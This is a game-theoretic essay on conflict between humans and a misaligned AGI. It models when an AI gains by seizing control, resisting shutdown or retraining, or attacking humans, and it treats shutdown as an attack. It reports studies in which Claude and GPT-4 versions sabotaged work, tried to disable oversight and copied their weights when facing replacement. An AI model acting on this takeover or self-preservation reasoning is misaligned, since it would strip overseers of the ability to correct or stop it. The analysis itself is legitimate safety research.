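There is good reason to count shutdown, deletion and retraining as attacks even when they are routine. If routine replacement counted as peace, the AI's peace payoff would have to include the prospect of being replaced. If that lowered the payoff to 600, say, the AI would prefer war at 1000, and its ranking would become that of a deadlock, although only the name of one outcome had changed. The game would no longer distinguish leaving the AI alone from replacing it on schedule, so it would not show that the AI prefers being left alone to war.

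### Acting against a system that has spread

Switching off a model in its owner's data centre is easy and almost certain to work. It becomes much harder once the model has copies on other people's computers. Owning the program gives a company no right to switch off those machines, and it may not know which ones they are. OpenAI's models came close to this point in the July breakout, when they got into the systems of Hugging Face and four other services. If a model could also run a copy of itself there, its owner's off switch would not stop that copy.

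In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) examined three last-resort options against an AI that has spread around the world. He chose options that could have global reach and the United States could carry out alone and at short notice.

The most drastic option is to detonate nuclear warheads in space, so that the electromagnetic pulses damage electronics on the ground. A single detonation would produce strong fields over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 of them. Reaching a tenth of the world's land would take about 150, with pauses between them to let the atmosphere recover. The AI's computers might survive even if the power grid did not, because a windowless building with metal siding reduces the field inside it tenfold, and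 large data centres may offer similar protection. Humans could cripple the systems they need to fight back while the AI recovered from backups, and other nuclear powers might mistake the detonations for a first strike and retaliate.

Shutting down the internet would be less violent, but it would severely disrupt essential services, and some of the network would probably keep working because it has so many redundant routes. The remaining option, releasing specialised AI programs to hunt down the rogue system, is more targeted, but Vermeer regards it as speculative, and the programs could themselves escape control. He concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to offer a reliable response, and that preventing the situation matters most.

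Vermeer's conclusion applies only to an AI that has already spread and threatens catastrophe. He leaves out more local measures, such as cutting the power to data centres, and attempts to deter or persuade the AI, though he expects all of these to be important parts of any strategy. So his report shows how much humans lose if they have to act after an owner's off switch has stopped being enough, but it doesn't show that the switch is useless.

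The person giving the order would probably change too. In a RAND exercise described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), participants played senior members of the US National Security Council and recommended a government response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. An AI company's payoffs may be a fair guide to what happens in its own data centre, but a government considering nuclear detonations in space has to count losses that no company would bear.

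These differences affect the humans' strike payoff. The published figure of 5000 assumes that a strike always works and destroys a sixth of the stakes, which is closer to a local shutdown than to anything in Vermeer's report. A strike against a spread AI might instead work half the time and destroy a third of the 6000 at stake, with a failed strike leading to the published war, worth 1000 to each side. Humans would then expect 2500 from striking (half of 4000 plus half of 1000). Peace would give them 3000, so they would no longer gain by attacking a peaceful AI, and their ranking would be that of a stag hunt. These inputs are only illustrative, but given Vermeer's account, it is hard to defend much better odds with much less destruction.

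### Exploiting the AI instead of destroying it

Humans might also keep a misaligned AI and make it work for them. Salib and Goldstein test the case of a law against deleting an AI or retraining it without its consent. Such a law would still allow humans to force the AI to work, because it would not entitle the AI to pursue its own goals. Humans then choose between holding back and exploiting the AI, while the AI chooses between obeying and attacking.

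| Exploit or hold back | AI obeys | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans hold back | 3000, 3000 | 0, 5000 |
| Humans exploit | 3500, 1500 | 1000, 1000 |

Exploiting is the humans' dominant move, so the AI can expect it and gets a higher payoff from obeying (1500) than from fighting (1000). Both sides end up better off than in a war.

The law transfers part of the humans' strike payoff (T) to the AI. The AI has to receive more than its war payoff (P), and humans have to keep more than their peace payoff (R), so a suitable transfer exists only if T > R + P. With the published numbers, R + P is 4000, so the arrangement works when T is 5000 and fails when T is 3999.

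This calculation assumes that the exploit/obey outcome is worth exactly as much in total as a successful strike. That is questionable, because deleting the AI ends its work. If that work, plus the damage humans avoid by not striking, added 500 to the total, there would be 4499 to divide, and any transfer between 1000 and 1499 would work again. The outcome is fragile, as Salib and Goldstein say, but a strike payoff of 3999 rules it out only if keeping the AI adds nothing.

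The figure of 1500 also needs defending. Salib and Goldstein say that penalties would make owners treat AIs somewhat better on average. But they point out that a company could comply with the law by keeping an old model and giving nearly all its computers to a successor, "starving" the old one. An AI that wants to go on existing might well prefer this to a dangerous war, but a goal-driven AI would get almost nothing from it, unless its work for humans happened to serve its own goal or it expected a better chance later. The exploit/obey equilibrium is therefore more plausible for an AI that values its own continuation than for the goal-driven kind that most of their argument concerns.

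Even where the equilibrium exists, kinder treatment would make humans less safe. The AI obeys only because humans are exploiting it, and if they left it alone, it could gain 5000 by attacking. The AI also has to believe that the law will last. Salib and Goldstein model doubt about this as a series of games whose last round has the original payoffs. An AI that expects this final round has reason to attack before it comes, and humans who realise this have reason to attack too. More generous rights do not solve the problem, because humans give up more under them and so have more reason to repeal the law.

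Anthropic's promise to keep model weights is more believable because storing them costs the company little. A promise to restart old models and let them pursue their goals would be worth more to the AI, but the company would have more reason to break it.

### How the choice of measure changes the game

The same calculation applies to storing a retired AI's weights as to exploitation, if a restart gives the AI 3000 at the humans' expense. If the probability of a restart is r, the AI's payoff as the victim is 3000r and the humans' payoff from striking is 5000 − 3000r. The AI accepts retirement if r is above one third, and humans still prefer retiring it to leaving it alone if r is below two thirds. When r is one half, the payoffs equal those for exploit/obey. The following table compares several measures, leaving the other published payoffs unchanged.

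| Human measure | Humans' strike payoff | AI's victim payoff | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 5000 | 0 | War |
| Retraining against the AI's old goal | 5000 | −500 | War |
| Retirement, 10% chance of restart | 4700 | 300 | War |
| Retirement, 50% chance of restart | 3500 | 1500 | Humans retire the AI and it accepts |
| Retirement, 80% chance of restart | 2600 | 2400 | No stable pair of moves |
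| Strike on an AI that has spread | 2500 | 500 | War |

The case with an 80% chance of restart is unstable because one side always has a reason to change its move. If the AI is peaceful, humans would rather leave it alone than retire it. If humans leave it alone, the AI would rather attack. If it attacks, humans would rather fight, and if humans fight, the AI would rather accept retirement, so the cycle repeats. A more generous offer therefore does not always make peace more secure.

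When the AI has spread, humans have a stag hunt ranking, but war still follows because the AI still has a prisoner's dilemma ranking. In every row, the AI gets 5000 from a successful strike and 3000 from peace, so its greed is 2000 whichever measure humans use. A milder measure can reduce what the AI has to fear, and if it reduces this fear enough, the AI will submit instead of fighting. But it gives the AI no reason to leave humans alone when they leave it alone.

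## Ranking the outcomes for the AI

In Salib and Goldstein's table, the AI gains 2000 by attacking humans who would have left it alone. Whether a real misaligned AGI would gain anything from such an attack depends on what it wants and what it could seize. The first question is whether it is greedy, because no reassurance can restrain a greedy AI. The second is whether it has a reason to fear humans.

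### A model of an AI that humans may shut down

Saklakov calculates when an AI should seize control. The AI earns a reward r in every time step it keeps running. It values a reward one step later at γ times the same reward now, where γ lies between 0 and 1, so an AI with γ close to 1 is patient. In each step, humans shut it down for good with probability p, after which it earns nothing. The AI can instead seize control, losing a one-off amount of reward C. Saklakov assumes that the takeover always succeeds and that humans can never shut the AI down afterwards.

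If the AI never seizes control, the chance that it is still running after t steps is (1 − p)^t. Its expected reward is then r + γ(1 − p)r + γ²(1 − p)²r and so on, which adds up to

r / (1 − γ(1 − p)).

If it seizes control at once, it pays C, earns nothing in that step, and then earns r in every later step:

−C + γr / (1 − γ).

It has no reason to wait, because the cost and the risk never change. If a takeover is worth its cost at all, it is worth most now. The AI therefore only has to compare these two values. If r is 1, so that the cost is measured in steps of reward, it gains by seizing control whenever C is less than

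C* = γ / (1 − γ) − 1 / (1 − γ(1 − p)).

Suppose a patient AI has γ = 0.99 and faces a 1% risk of shutdown at each step. It values a free takeover at 0.99/0.01 = 99 and staying under human control at 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99) = 50.25. The difference is 48.75, so it would give up almost 49 steps of reward to escape the risk. The table gives this case and three others, the last of which is not in Saklakov's paper.

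| Patience γ | Shutdown risk p | Free takeover | Staying under control | Highest cost worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 99 | 50.25 | 48.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 5.26 | 3.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.33 | −0.33 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 99 | 100 | −1 |

The impatient AI in the third row has a 50% chance of being shut down in every step, but it would refuse to take over even if it lost only the current step's reward by doing so. It cares too little about later steps for their rewards to make up for that loss.

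Saklakov doesn't say how long a step is, so a 1% risk per step is hard to picture. If a step is a day, the patient AI values a reward 69 days away at half as much as one today, and it can expect humans to shut it down after about 100 days. But much smaller risks can also make a free takeover worthwhile for the AI. With γ = 0.99, any risk above 1 in 9,801 per step is enough, which is about one shutdown in 27 years with daily steps.

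### What the AI does if humans leave it alone

The last row of the table is the most important for deciding which game this is. If p = 0, staying under control is worth r/(1 − γ), and the gain from seizing control is

−C + γr/(1 − γ) − r/(1 − γ) = −C − r.

However patient it is, an AI in this model never attacks humans who are certain not to shut it down. It would lose the cost of the takeover and one step's reward and gain nothing, because it earns the same r per step whether or not humans are in charge. Its only reason to take over is to avoid being shut down. In the first example, the risk of shutdown lowers the value of staying under control by 49.75. Subtracting the one step of reward lost in a takeover leaves the 48.75 in the table.

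This undercuts Saklakov's conclusion that no peaceful equilibrium exists when the AI loses nothing by seizing control. His derivation holds p fixed even when humans decide to trust the AI. But humans choose whether to shut the AI down. If they trust it and leave it running, p should be 0 in that cell of the payoff table, and the AI then loses C + r by attacking. Saklakov also assumes that humans do best by trusting an AI that cooperates. Neither side would then gain by breaking the peace, so peace is an equilibrium.

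To compare all four of the AI's payoffs, suppose that γ = 0.99, r = 1 and C = 10, and that a human attack is certain to shut the AI down after the current step.

| AI's payoffs only | AI holds back | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans hold back | 100 | 89 |
| Humans attack | 1 | 89 |

The AI does best to hold back if humans do (100 against 89) and to attack if they attack (89 against 1), which is the stag hunt pattern. Saklakov himself introduces the situation as an assurance game with one peaceful and one violent equilibrium. He acknowledges that he keeps the AI's incentive fixed, although an AI that expected an attack would have more reason to seize control, because the expectation raises p. He doesn't apply the same reasoning to trust, which lowers p and can remove the incentive.

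His theorem is still useful if humans cannot reduce p to zero. An owner who wants to keep an AI running today may sell the company or find a better model next year. If the lowest risk humans can credibly offer is 1% per step, the patient AI will attack even when they are as peaceful as they can be, provided a takeover costs less than 48.75. With a cost of 10, it would hold back only if the risk were below about 1 in 800 per step. The disagreement is therefore about how firmly humans can commit themselves, and a patient AI requires a very firm commitment.

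The assumption that a takeover always succeeds also matters. If a failed attempt left the AI with nothing, the patient AI facing a 1% shutdown risk would need a 51% chance of success to attempt even a takeover that involved no losses, and a 61% chance if the attempt involved a loss of 10. Saklakov is describing an AI that can reliably overpower humans, which belongs in the high band of power. An AI in the middle band might well prefer to accept the risk of shutdown. If it expected certain shutdown, however, it would have so little to lose that it would fight with any chance of success above one in nine.

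### Whether the AI wants what humans have

Saklakov's model assumes that an AI gains nothing from a takeover except safety. This assumption rules out greed, so the model can't show whether greed is likely. Salib and Goldstein think a misaligned AI's first reason to attack would be to avoid shutdown, but they also expect it to want the resources that humans use.

Saklakov's model can include this motive if seizing control multiplies the AI's reward per step by k. With γ = 0.99, a cost of 10 and no risk of shutdown, a takeover is worth 99k − 10 and peace is worth 100. The AI is greedy if k is more than 1.11, so a patient AI needs to expect only an 11% improvement before it attacks humans who would never have harmed it. In Salib and Goldstein's table the improvement is two thirds (5000 against 3000), while Saklakov assumes there is none. This difference largely determines whether the AI's payoffs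 fit a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt.

The test for greed drawn from Salib and Goldstein's table is whether the expected yield of a strike, π(1 − d), is larger than the AI's share at peace, s. It doesn't depend on steps or discounting. The numbers in the two cases below are invented to illustrate the test.

In one example, an AI has copies on many outside computers. Its strike has a 70% chance of success and destroys a fifth of the stakes, so the strike is worth 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 of them. The AI would have only 0.30 at peace, so it is greedy. If it has an even chance of winning a war that destroys half the stakes, war is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to it, and its ranking is that of a prisoner's dilemma.

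While the same AI still runs only in its owner's data centre, its strike has a 30% chance of success and destroys a quarter of the stakes. Striking is therefore worth 0.225, less than the 0.30 it gets from peace, so the AI is not greedy. If it has a one-in-five chance of winning a war that destroys half the stakes, it still does better to fight (0.10) than to submit (0), and its ranking is that of a stag hunt.

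A share of 30% is generous, though. An AI that belongs to a company has almost nothing of its own, since the company owns its time and whatever it earns. If s is close to zero, even the AI in the data centre passes the test for greed, and it may also prefer war to peace. Today's arrangements therefore make the test easy to pass, but passing doesn't settle the matter, because the test also assumes that the AI always wants more resources.

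### Goals that strengthen or weaken greed

An AI that wants to prove as many theorems as possible can always use another computer. For an AI with an open-ended goal like this, twice the resources are worth roughly twice as much, and the test above applies without changes.

Other goals can be completed. Suppose an AI needs only a tenth of the stakes to do everything it wants. Peace gives it 30%, so it is certain to succeed. A strike with a 70% chance of success would make that uncertain, so the AI does better to leave peaceful humans alone. It would still fight if humans were about to shut it down, because it would otherwise have no chance of reaching its goal. It therefore ranks the outcomes as in a stag hunt, even though its strike is as powerful as that of the greedy AI with copies on outside computers.

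An AI with a modest goal may still strike, because it compares its chance of reaching the goal by striking with its chance if it stays at peace. If it thinks humans will interfere one time in ten even when they seem peaceful, a strike with a 95% chance of success looks better than waiting. Its motive is then fear of interference, which a credible promise from humans could remove.

A short-lived goal also weakens greed, because the drawbacks of a takeover come early and the benefits late. An AI that cares only about finishing this week's task would gain little from controlling computers next year. Saklakov regards short-sighted AIs as less worrying for this reason, but notes that they may be ineffective at long-term tasks. That gives companies a commercial reason to build AIs that care about the longer term.

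The AI may also care about something that an attack would destroy. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. A misaligned AI could have similarly mixed goals. In Salib and Goldstein's example, its goals overlap with its owner's by forty percent. If harm to humans halved the value of a successful strike, the payoff from striking for the greedy AI with copies on outside computers would fall from 0.56 to 0.28, and it would prefer the 0.30 it gets at peace.

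So misalignment alone does not imply greed. Thorstad gives the example of an AI that slightly overvalues situations in which humans drink green tea, which is misaligned but not dangerous. To be dangerous, he argues, an AI must put far too little weight on the disempowerment of humans, or value something else so highly that achievable amounts of it outweigh that harm. Saklakov's model can represent an aversion to harming humans as a higher cost C. He makes C enormous for a fully aligned AI, which therefore never attacks, but a partly aligned AI would have an intermediate C.

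### An AI that is unsure what humans want

Everything so far assumes the AI loses something when humans switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot for which this need not be true. Its only aim is to do what is good for a human, but it doesn't know exactly what that is. It is considering an action and has three choices. It can act at once and bypass the human, for example by disabling its off switch. It can propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which has a payoff of 0.

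Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2. If the robot waits and leaves the off switch alone, a human who knows which case is true will allow the good action and stop the bad one, so waiting has an expected value of 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the human always judges correctly, the robot never loses by waiting, and it strictly gains whenever it thinks the action might be either good or bad. This is because the robot prefers shutdown to acting in exactly the cases where the human would choose shutdown.

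They contrast this with a random shutdown, like a lightning strike. It gives the robot no information about whether the action was a good one, so the robot never does better by waiting than by choosing the better of acting and switching itself off. Saklakov's AI is in this position, because p is the same whether or not humans have a good reason to shut it down.

The result depends on how often the human errs. If the human in the example makes the wrong decision with probability ε, waiting is worth 6 − 10ε, and the robot defers only if the human errs less than 40% of the time. If the robot becomes 95% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10ε, so it overrides a human who errs more than 5% of the time. This is sometimes desirable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let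 the toddler switch it off.

Their calculations for fallible humans use particular probability distributions for the robot's beliefs and the human's mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers arbitrary distributions and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) assumes the robot is uncertain because it has to learn what humans prefer. It too warns that a robot has less reason to defer if it is too certain of what a human wants and knows the human is irrational.

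A designer cannot solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence warrants produces less value for its user. The loss grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from. Their model also assumes that the robot learns only from the human's decision. If it had other sources of information, it might disable the off switch, learn what it needed to know, and then decide for itself.

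The main limit of the off-switch game is that it gives a misaligned AGI no reason to defer. An AI that wants to prove theorems learns nothing about their value when a human reaches for the switch. The game shows how to build an AI that stays out of the conflict, but it doesn't change how an AI already in the conflict ranks the outcomes. An AI built to serve people could also become misaligned if it grew confident in a mistaken idea of what they want, and that confidence would give it a reason to resist correction.

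### What theorems about typical goals prove

Nobody knows what goals a future AGI will have, so some researchers ask what most possible goals would lead it to do. The best-known results come from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They model an agent that moves between a finite number of states, each with a reward, and always follows the best possible plan. Shutdown is a state the agent can never leave. To define "most" goals, they take any assignment of rewards to states and consider every way of rearranging it. They prove that, in many such environments, at least as many rearrangements make it best to avoid shutdown as make shutdown best.

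Suppose an agent must end up in one of ten states for good, one of which is shutdown, and the ten rewards all differ. Shutdown gets the highest reward in one tenth of the ways to assign those rewards to the states, so the other nine tenths favour staying on. With thousands of alternatives, the share that favours shutdown becomes tiny. Turner and colleagues give the example of the video game Pac-Man, where staying alive leaves so many more outcomes open that it is optimal for most reward functions, including ones very different from the game's usual score.

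Saklakov relies on this work for his claim that a misaligned AI will almost always want to remove its off switch. But he says the exceptions have zero probability, which is more than the theorem proves. In the example with ten states, one in ten cases is an exception.

The theorem also doesn't establish greed, meaning that the AI gains by attacking humans who leave it alone. It shows that shutdown is a poor outcome for most goals, which helps explain why an AI would fear a human attack. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they write that they do not yet formally understand when or why power-seeking disempowers other agents. Thorstad makes the same objection. Power in the theorem means being well placed to achieve one's goals, and an AI could seek that kind of power to save the whales.

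Turner and colleagues say their results cover only optimal plans in finite environments. They add that learned behaviour in complex environments is rarely optimal, although they expect the main conclusions to carry over. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the theory to learned behaviour.

Thorstad's strongest objection is to counting states. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that agents with most goals would prefer to go there. Either this is an easy way to make AI safe, or a sensible agent would see that Dreamland is much like shutdown and treat it the same way, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to its behaviour. Thorstad adds that it isn't luck that he prefers helping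 an old lady across the street to robbing her, even though there are many more ways to harm her than to help, because his upbringing did not pick his values at random, and training does not pick an AI's values at random either.

I find this a persuasive argument against reading the theorem as a probability. Turner and colleagues partly accept it, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but they add that it may be hard to avoid rewards that encourage harmful power-seeking. Thorstad is less convincing when he argues that training will get the goals roughly right. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer quickly, and it refused on moral grounds. A model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what it would do while pursuing a goal. Salib and Goldstein describe two studies that tested behaviour more directly, in which versions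 of Claude and GPT-4 learned that systems with different goals would replace them. The models introduced subtle mistakes into their work, tried to disable oversight, and copied what they believed to be their own weights to other servers. Because the models faced replacement, their behaviour is evidence of something like fear, and we can infer little from it about whether they would have attacked if left alone.

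Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, makes fewer assumptions about the agent's goals and surroundings. His agent maximises the expected value of a goal drawn at random, with no outcome favoured in advance. He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but the claim predicts little, because in many situations it is impossible to rank the agent's options by power without knowing what the agent wants. The claim predicts more when the agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. The test for greed gives a similar result, because a strike is worth more as its chance of success rises. The general theory predicts least about greed for an AI in the middle band, which might lose. Whether that AI is greedy depends on its particular goal, its share at peace and its chance of winning.

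## Ranking the outcomes for humans

Published models differ on whether humans are greedy, meaning that they would gain by disabling a misaligned AI that would have left them alone. This should be easier to work out than whether a future AGI is greedy, because humans know their own goals better. In Salib and Goldstein's table, humans get 5000 from a successful strike and 3000 from peace. Saklakov gives no numbers for the human side, but he ranks peace highest, then shutting down an AI that would have cooperated, then war, and finally trusting an AI that attacks. That is a stag hunt ranking, so the humans in his model are not greedy.

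The disagreement is about what a peaceful AI does for humans. Saklakov assumes it provides benefits, which humans would lose by shutting it down. Salib and Goldstein describe a misaligned system as using up resources "while providing nothing of value to the AI company".

### What the owner gains from a shutdown

The company owns all of the AI's time, so it loses every hour of computing that the AI spends on a goal the company does not share. Salib and Goldstein add that the AI might actively harm the company, for example by offering to move to a competitor in return for resources or a little freedom, or by manipulating its owners into projects that serve the AI's own goals.

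They compare a system whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40% to a replacement with an 80% overlap. The comparison gives a rough idea of what a shutdown is worth, and also implies that the first system is worth something. Suppose earnings rise in proportion to the overlap, so that the first system earns 40 a year and the replacement would earn 80. The table compares the company's earnings over three years, with invented costs and delays.

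| What the company does | Earnings over three years |
|---|---|
| Leaves the AI running | 120 |
| Replaces it with a successor that is ready now | 240 |
| Shuts it down, then spends a year and 30 on training a successor | 130 |
| Shuts it down, then spends 18 months and 30 on training | 90 |
| Replaces it now, with a one-in-four chance that the successor is better aligned | 150 |
| Shuts it down and trains for a year, with the same one-in-four chance | 70 |

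The company gains a lot if it has a good successor ready and may lose if it doesn't. Software companies usually have the new version ready before they withdraw the old one, which supports Salib and Goldstein. But the first misaligned AGI might be its owner's most capable model, with nothing comparable to take its place. A successor trained in the same way could also have the same faults, unless the company has found their cause.

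### The company and the public

The table assumes that the shutdown works. If it fails, the AI has a strong reason to fight back, and most of the people it might harm have no share in the company's earnings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this kind of mismatch as a market failure: companies may spend too little on preventing harms that fall on third parties, especially if the harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. A war with an AGI would probably be easy to trace, but the mismatch would remain because the harm would be larger than anything the company could lose.

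This invented example gives the company and the public separate payoffs. The public gains a little from a better-aligned AI but has far more to lose in a war.

| Outcome | Company | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides hold back | 40 | 60 |
| Strike succeeds | 80 | 70 |
| War, including a strike that fails | −100 | −5,000 |
| Humans hold back and the AI attacks | −200 | −10,000 |

If a strike has a 5% chance of failing, the company's expected payoff from attacking a peaceful AI is 0.95 × 80 − 0.05 × 100 = 71, which is better than the 40 it gets from mutual peace. The public's is 0.95 × 70 − 0.05 × 5,000 = −183.5, which is worse than the 60 it gets from mutual peace. Both would rather fight than let the AI win unopposed. The company therefore has a prisoner's dilemma ranking and the public has a stag hunt ranking, even though both face the same AI and are considering the same shutdown.

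The company gains from a strike if the chance of failure is below two in nine, while the public gains only if it is below about one in 500. Between those two figures, the company would attack an AI that the public would rather leave alone. The gap shrinks if the company's leaders also count the danger to their own lives. If that lowered their payoff from war to −2,000, they would accept a risk of only about one in 50, which is still ten times what the public would accept.

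*Political Bias and War* (Jackson and Morelli, 2007) studies a similar problem in leaders who take their countries to war. It defines a leader's political bias as the leader's share of the gains from war, divided by the share of the country's wealth that the leader has at risk. An unbiased leader has a bias of 1 and weighs war as the whole country would. Suppose two equally rich countries are equally likely to win, war costs each of them a tenth of its wealth, and the winner takes half of the loser's. Under the paper's formulas, an unbiased leader prefers peace. A leader with a bias above 1.4 wants war, although an unbiased opponent can still buy peace if the two can make a binding agreement. Above a bias of about 2.3, the opponent would rather fight than pay enough to prevent the war.

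A company that kept 30% of the gains from a shutdown and bore 10% of the losses from a failed one would have a bias of 3. The parallel is imperfect because a country in the model gains no advantage by striking first. But it shows that a decision-maker's bias can cause a conflict even when both sides know exactly how strong the other is.

Making the company pay for more of the damage would bring its ranking closer to the public's. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies this idea to a race between two developers, each of which ignores the ruin that its own AGI might bring on the other. The paper proposes a liability that falls only on a developer that deploys an unsafe system. The larger the liability, the more valuable an AGI must be to be worth deploying. The developer deposits the money before deploying and gets it back only after a safe deployment, so it can't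 avoid the liability by going bankrupt.

In the example above, a liability of more than 620 for a failed shutdown would remove the company's greed. The liability would also have to cover the damage from an unopposed AI attack. Otherwise, war would cost the company more than 720 and surrender only 200, so the company would give way to an AI that attacked.

### An economy that depends on the AI

The public could lose from a successful shutdown, not only a failed one, if hospitals, power grids or supply chains had come to rely on the AI. *From Conflict to Coexistence*, a draft posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2025, explores this possibility by changing the payoffs in Salib and Goldstein's table, where attacking is the dominant strategy for both sides.

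In the first variation, moderate integration, the AI handles much of the logistics and the balancing of the electricity grid, but humans still run the power plants and data centres.

| Moderate integration | AI holds back | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans hold back | 3500, 3500 | 0, 4000 |
| Humans attack | 3000, 0 | 500, 500 |

Humans no longer gain by attacking a peaceful AI, since shutting it down gives them 3000 and leaving it alone gives them 3500. The AI still gains by attacking peaceful humans (4000 against 3500), and it also does better to fight if they attack (500 against 0). Attack is therefore dominant for the AI but not for humans. Humans who know the AI's payoffs can conclude that it will attack, so they do better to attack too and get 500 instead of 0. With integration, mutual attack is still the only equilibrium, but it is worth half as much to each side as in the original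 table.

Under deep integration, the AI relies on human labour to expand and maintain its data centres and to extract raw materials. The AI's work has made humans much richer.

| Deep integration | AI holds back | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans hold back | 4000, 4000 | 0, 3000 |
| Humans attack | 2000, 0 | 500, 500 |

Each side now does better to hold back if the other holds back, and to attack if the other attacks. If both hold back, each gets 4000, whereas attacking a side that holds back would give humans 2000 or the AI 3000. This is a stag hunt, so peace is an equilibrium, though only if each side trusts the other enough.

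Between these tables, the AI's strike payoff fell from 4000 to 3000 and its peace payoff rose from 3500 to 4000. The fall alone is enough to end its greed, while the rise alone would only make it indifferent between attacking and holding back. The result therefore depends mainly on how much an AI would lose by having to manage without human workers, and that depends on robotics as much as on economics. An AI that could maintain its own data centres might be as deeply integrated as before and still gain by attacking.

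### Laboratories and states as players

The post also replaces "humans" with particular organisations, starting with the laboratory that built the AGI. At an early stage, the AGI needs the laboratory's computers, maintenance and money. An attack would also help a rival laboratory, whose own AGI might then neutralise the first one. The first AGI therefore gets only 1500 from a successful attack and 4000 from peace. Later, when it has spread across several systems and found its own resources and partners, an attack is worth 5000. At either stage, the laboratory gets 2000 from shutting down a peaceful AGI and 4000 from peace.

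This laboratory has a stag hunt ranking because the post assumes that it would fall behind its competitors without its AGI. Salib and Goldstein expect an owner to gain from a shutdown because they assume that it has something better to install. Both could be right about different companies, or about the same company at different times. Competition may even make an owner prefer to keep a dangerous AI running when the public wants it shut down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious rivals, and a company that withdrew its best model would run the same risk.

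The other organisation is a state that has built an AGI into its defence, intelligence and economic planning.

| State and AGI | AI holds back | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 3500, 3600 | 400, 1800 |
| State attacks | 1500, 200 | 1000, 700 |

The state would lose 2000 by shutting down a cooperative AGI, because the shutdown would disrupt financial markets, supply chains, energy and transport, and leave it behind rival powers. The AGI would lose 1800 by attacking a peaceful state. It could seize control, but power, cooling and hardware would start to fail within days without people to maintain them. Each side still does better to fight than to submit, so this is another stag hunt. The AGI's low attack payoff assumes it could neither replace the maintenance workers nor make them keep working. If it could do either, and an attack was worth more than 3600, peace would no longer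 be an equilibrium.

A government would bear more of the harm from a failed shutdown than a company would, but its interests also differ from humanity's. Saklakov warns that human groups who fear each other's use of an AGI may race to capture it or compete for its loyalty. A faction that promised an AGI rewards for its support could give it a reason to fight other humans, even if it had none before. He suggests off switches that several parties monitor together. If no group feared that another would misuse the AGI, humans could keep its risk of being shut down low and avoid provoking it.

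The post then adds a third move for each side. The state can choose "managed integration", in which it gives the AGI a limited political voice, perhaps 15% of the seats in the legislature, and increases its computing power in stages as long as it follows agreed rules. The state also ensures that the AGI's machines need human maintenance. The AGI can choose "strategic entrenchment", in which it makes itself hard to remove by becoming essential, building up backups and finding political allies. If both sides choose these moves, each gets 4800, more than from any other combination.

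The post describes this as the only equilibrium in which each side settles on one move, but mutual attack is another. Mutual attack gives each side 500, and neither can get more by switching while the other attacks. This equilibrium is weak, because neither side would lose anything by switching to its new move. The figure of 4800 raises a more serious doubt, because it assumes that a state practising managed integration is better off when the AGI entrenches itself than when it simply holds back, which would give the state 4500. But entrenchment makes the AGI harder to stop if it later turns hostile, and a state might well value its ability to stop the AGI at more than the 300 it gains.

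### When only one side is greedy

The table below gives each side's greed (T − R) in the games with two moves.

| Game | Human greed | AI greed | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salib and Goldstein's original | 2000 | 2000 | War |
| Moderate integration | −500 | 500 | War |
| Deep integration | −2000 | −1000 | Peace or war |
| Laboratory, early stage | −2000 | −2500 | Peace or war |
| Laboratory, later stage | −2000 | 1000 | War |
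| State | −2000 | −1800 | Peace or war |

Humans are greedy only in the original game, yet war is also the only equilibrium in two of the others. War results in both because attacking is the AI's dominant strategy and humans would rather fight than submit. Removing human greed alone therefore does not make peace possible.

Saklakov's result has the same structure, although he writes that preempting becomes the humans' "dominant strategy" when the AI loses nothing by seizing control. Under his own ranking, preempting is the humans' best reply to an AI they expect to fight, but it is never dominant, because they would still rather trust an AI that cooperates.

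The same thing can happen with the roles reversed. Suppose the AI has a stag hunt ranking, so it would keep the peace if humans did, but the company that owns it has the prisoner's dilemma ranking from the invented example. The AI expects a shutdown and attacks to prevent it. War follows even though the AI and the public both prefer peace, because the law lets the company decide. This is the strongest reason not to treat humans as one player. Giving a public body a veto over shutdowns could then make peace possible without changing the AI, provided the AI knew about the veto and believed it would last.

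If only one side is greedy, the other might be able to keep the peace by giving it part of its own payoff. In the later-stage laboratory game, the AGI needs more than 1000 extra from peace to prefer it to a strike, and the laboratory can give up to 2000 before it becomes greedy itself. If the laboratory gives 1500, it gets 2500 from peace and 2000 from a strike, while the AGI gets 5500 from peace and 5000 from a strike. This makes the game a stag hunt, although the post treats conflict as the only possible result at this stage.

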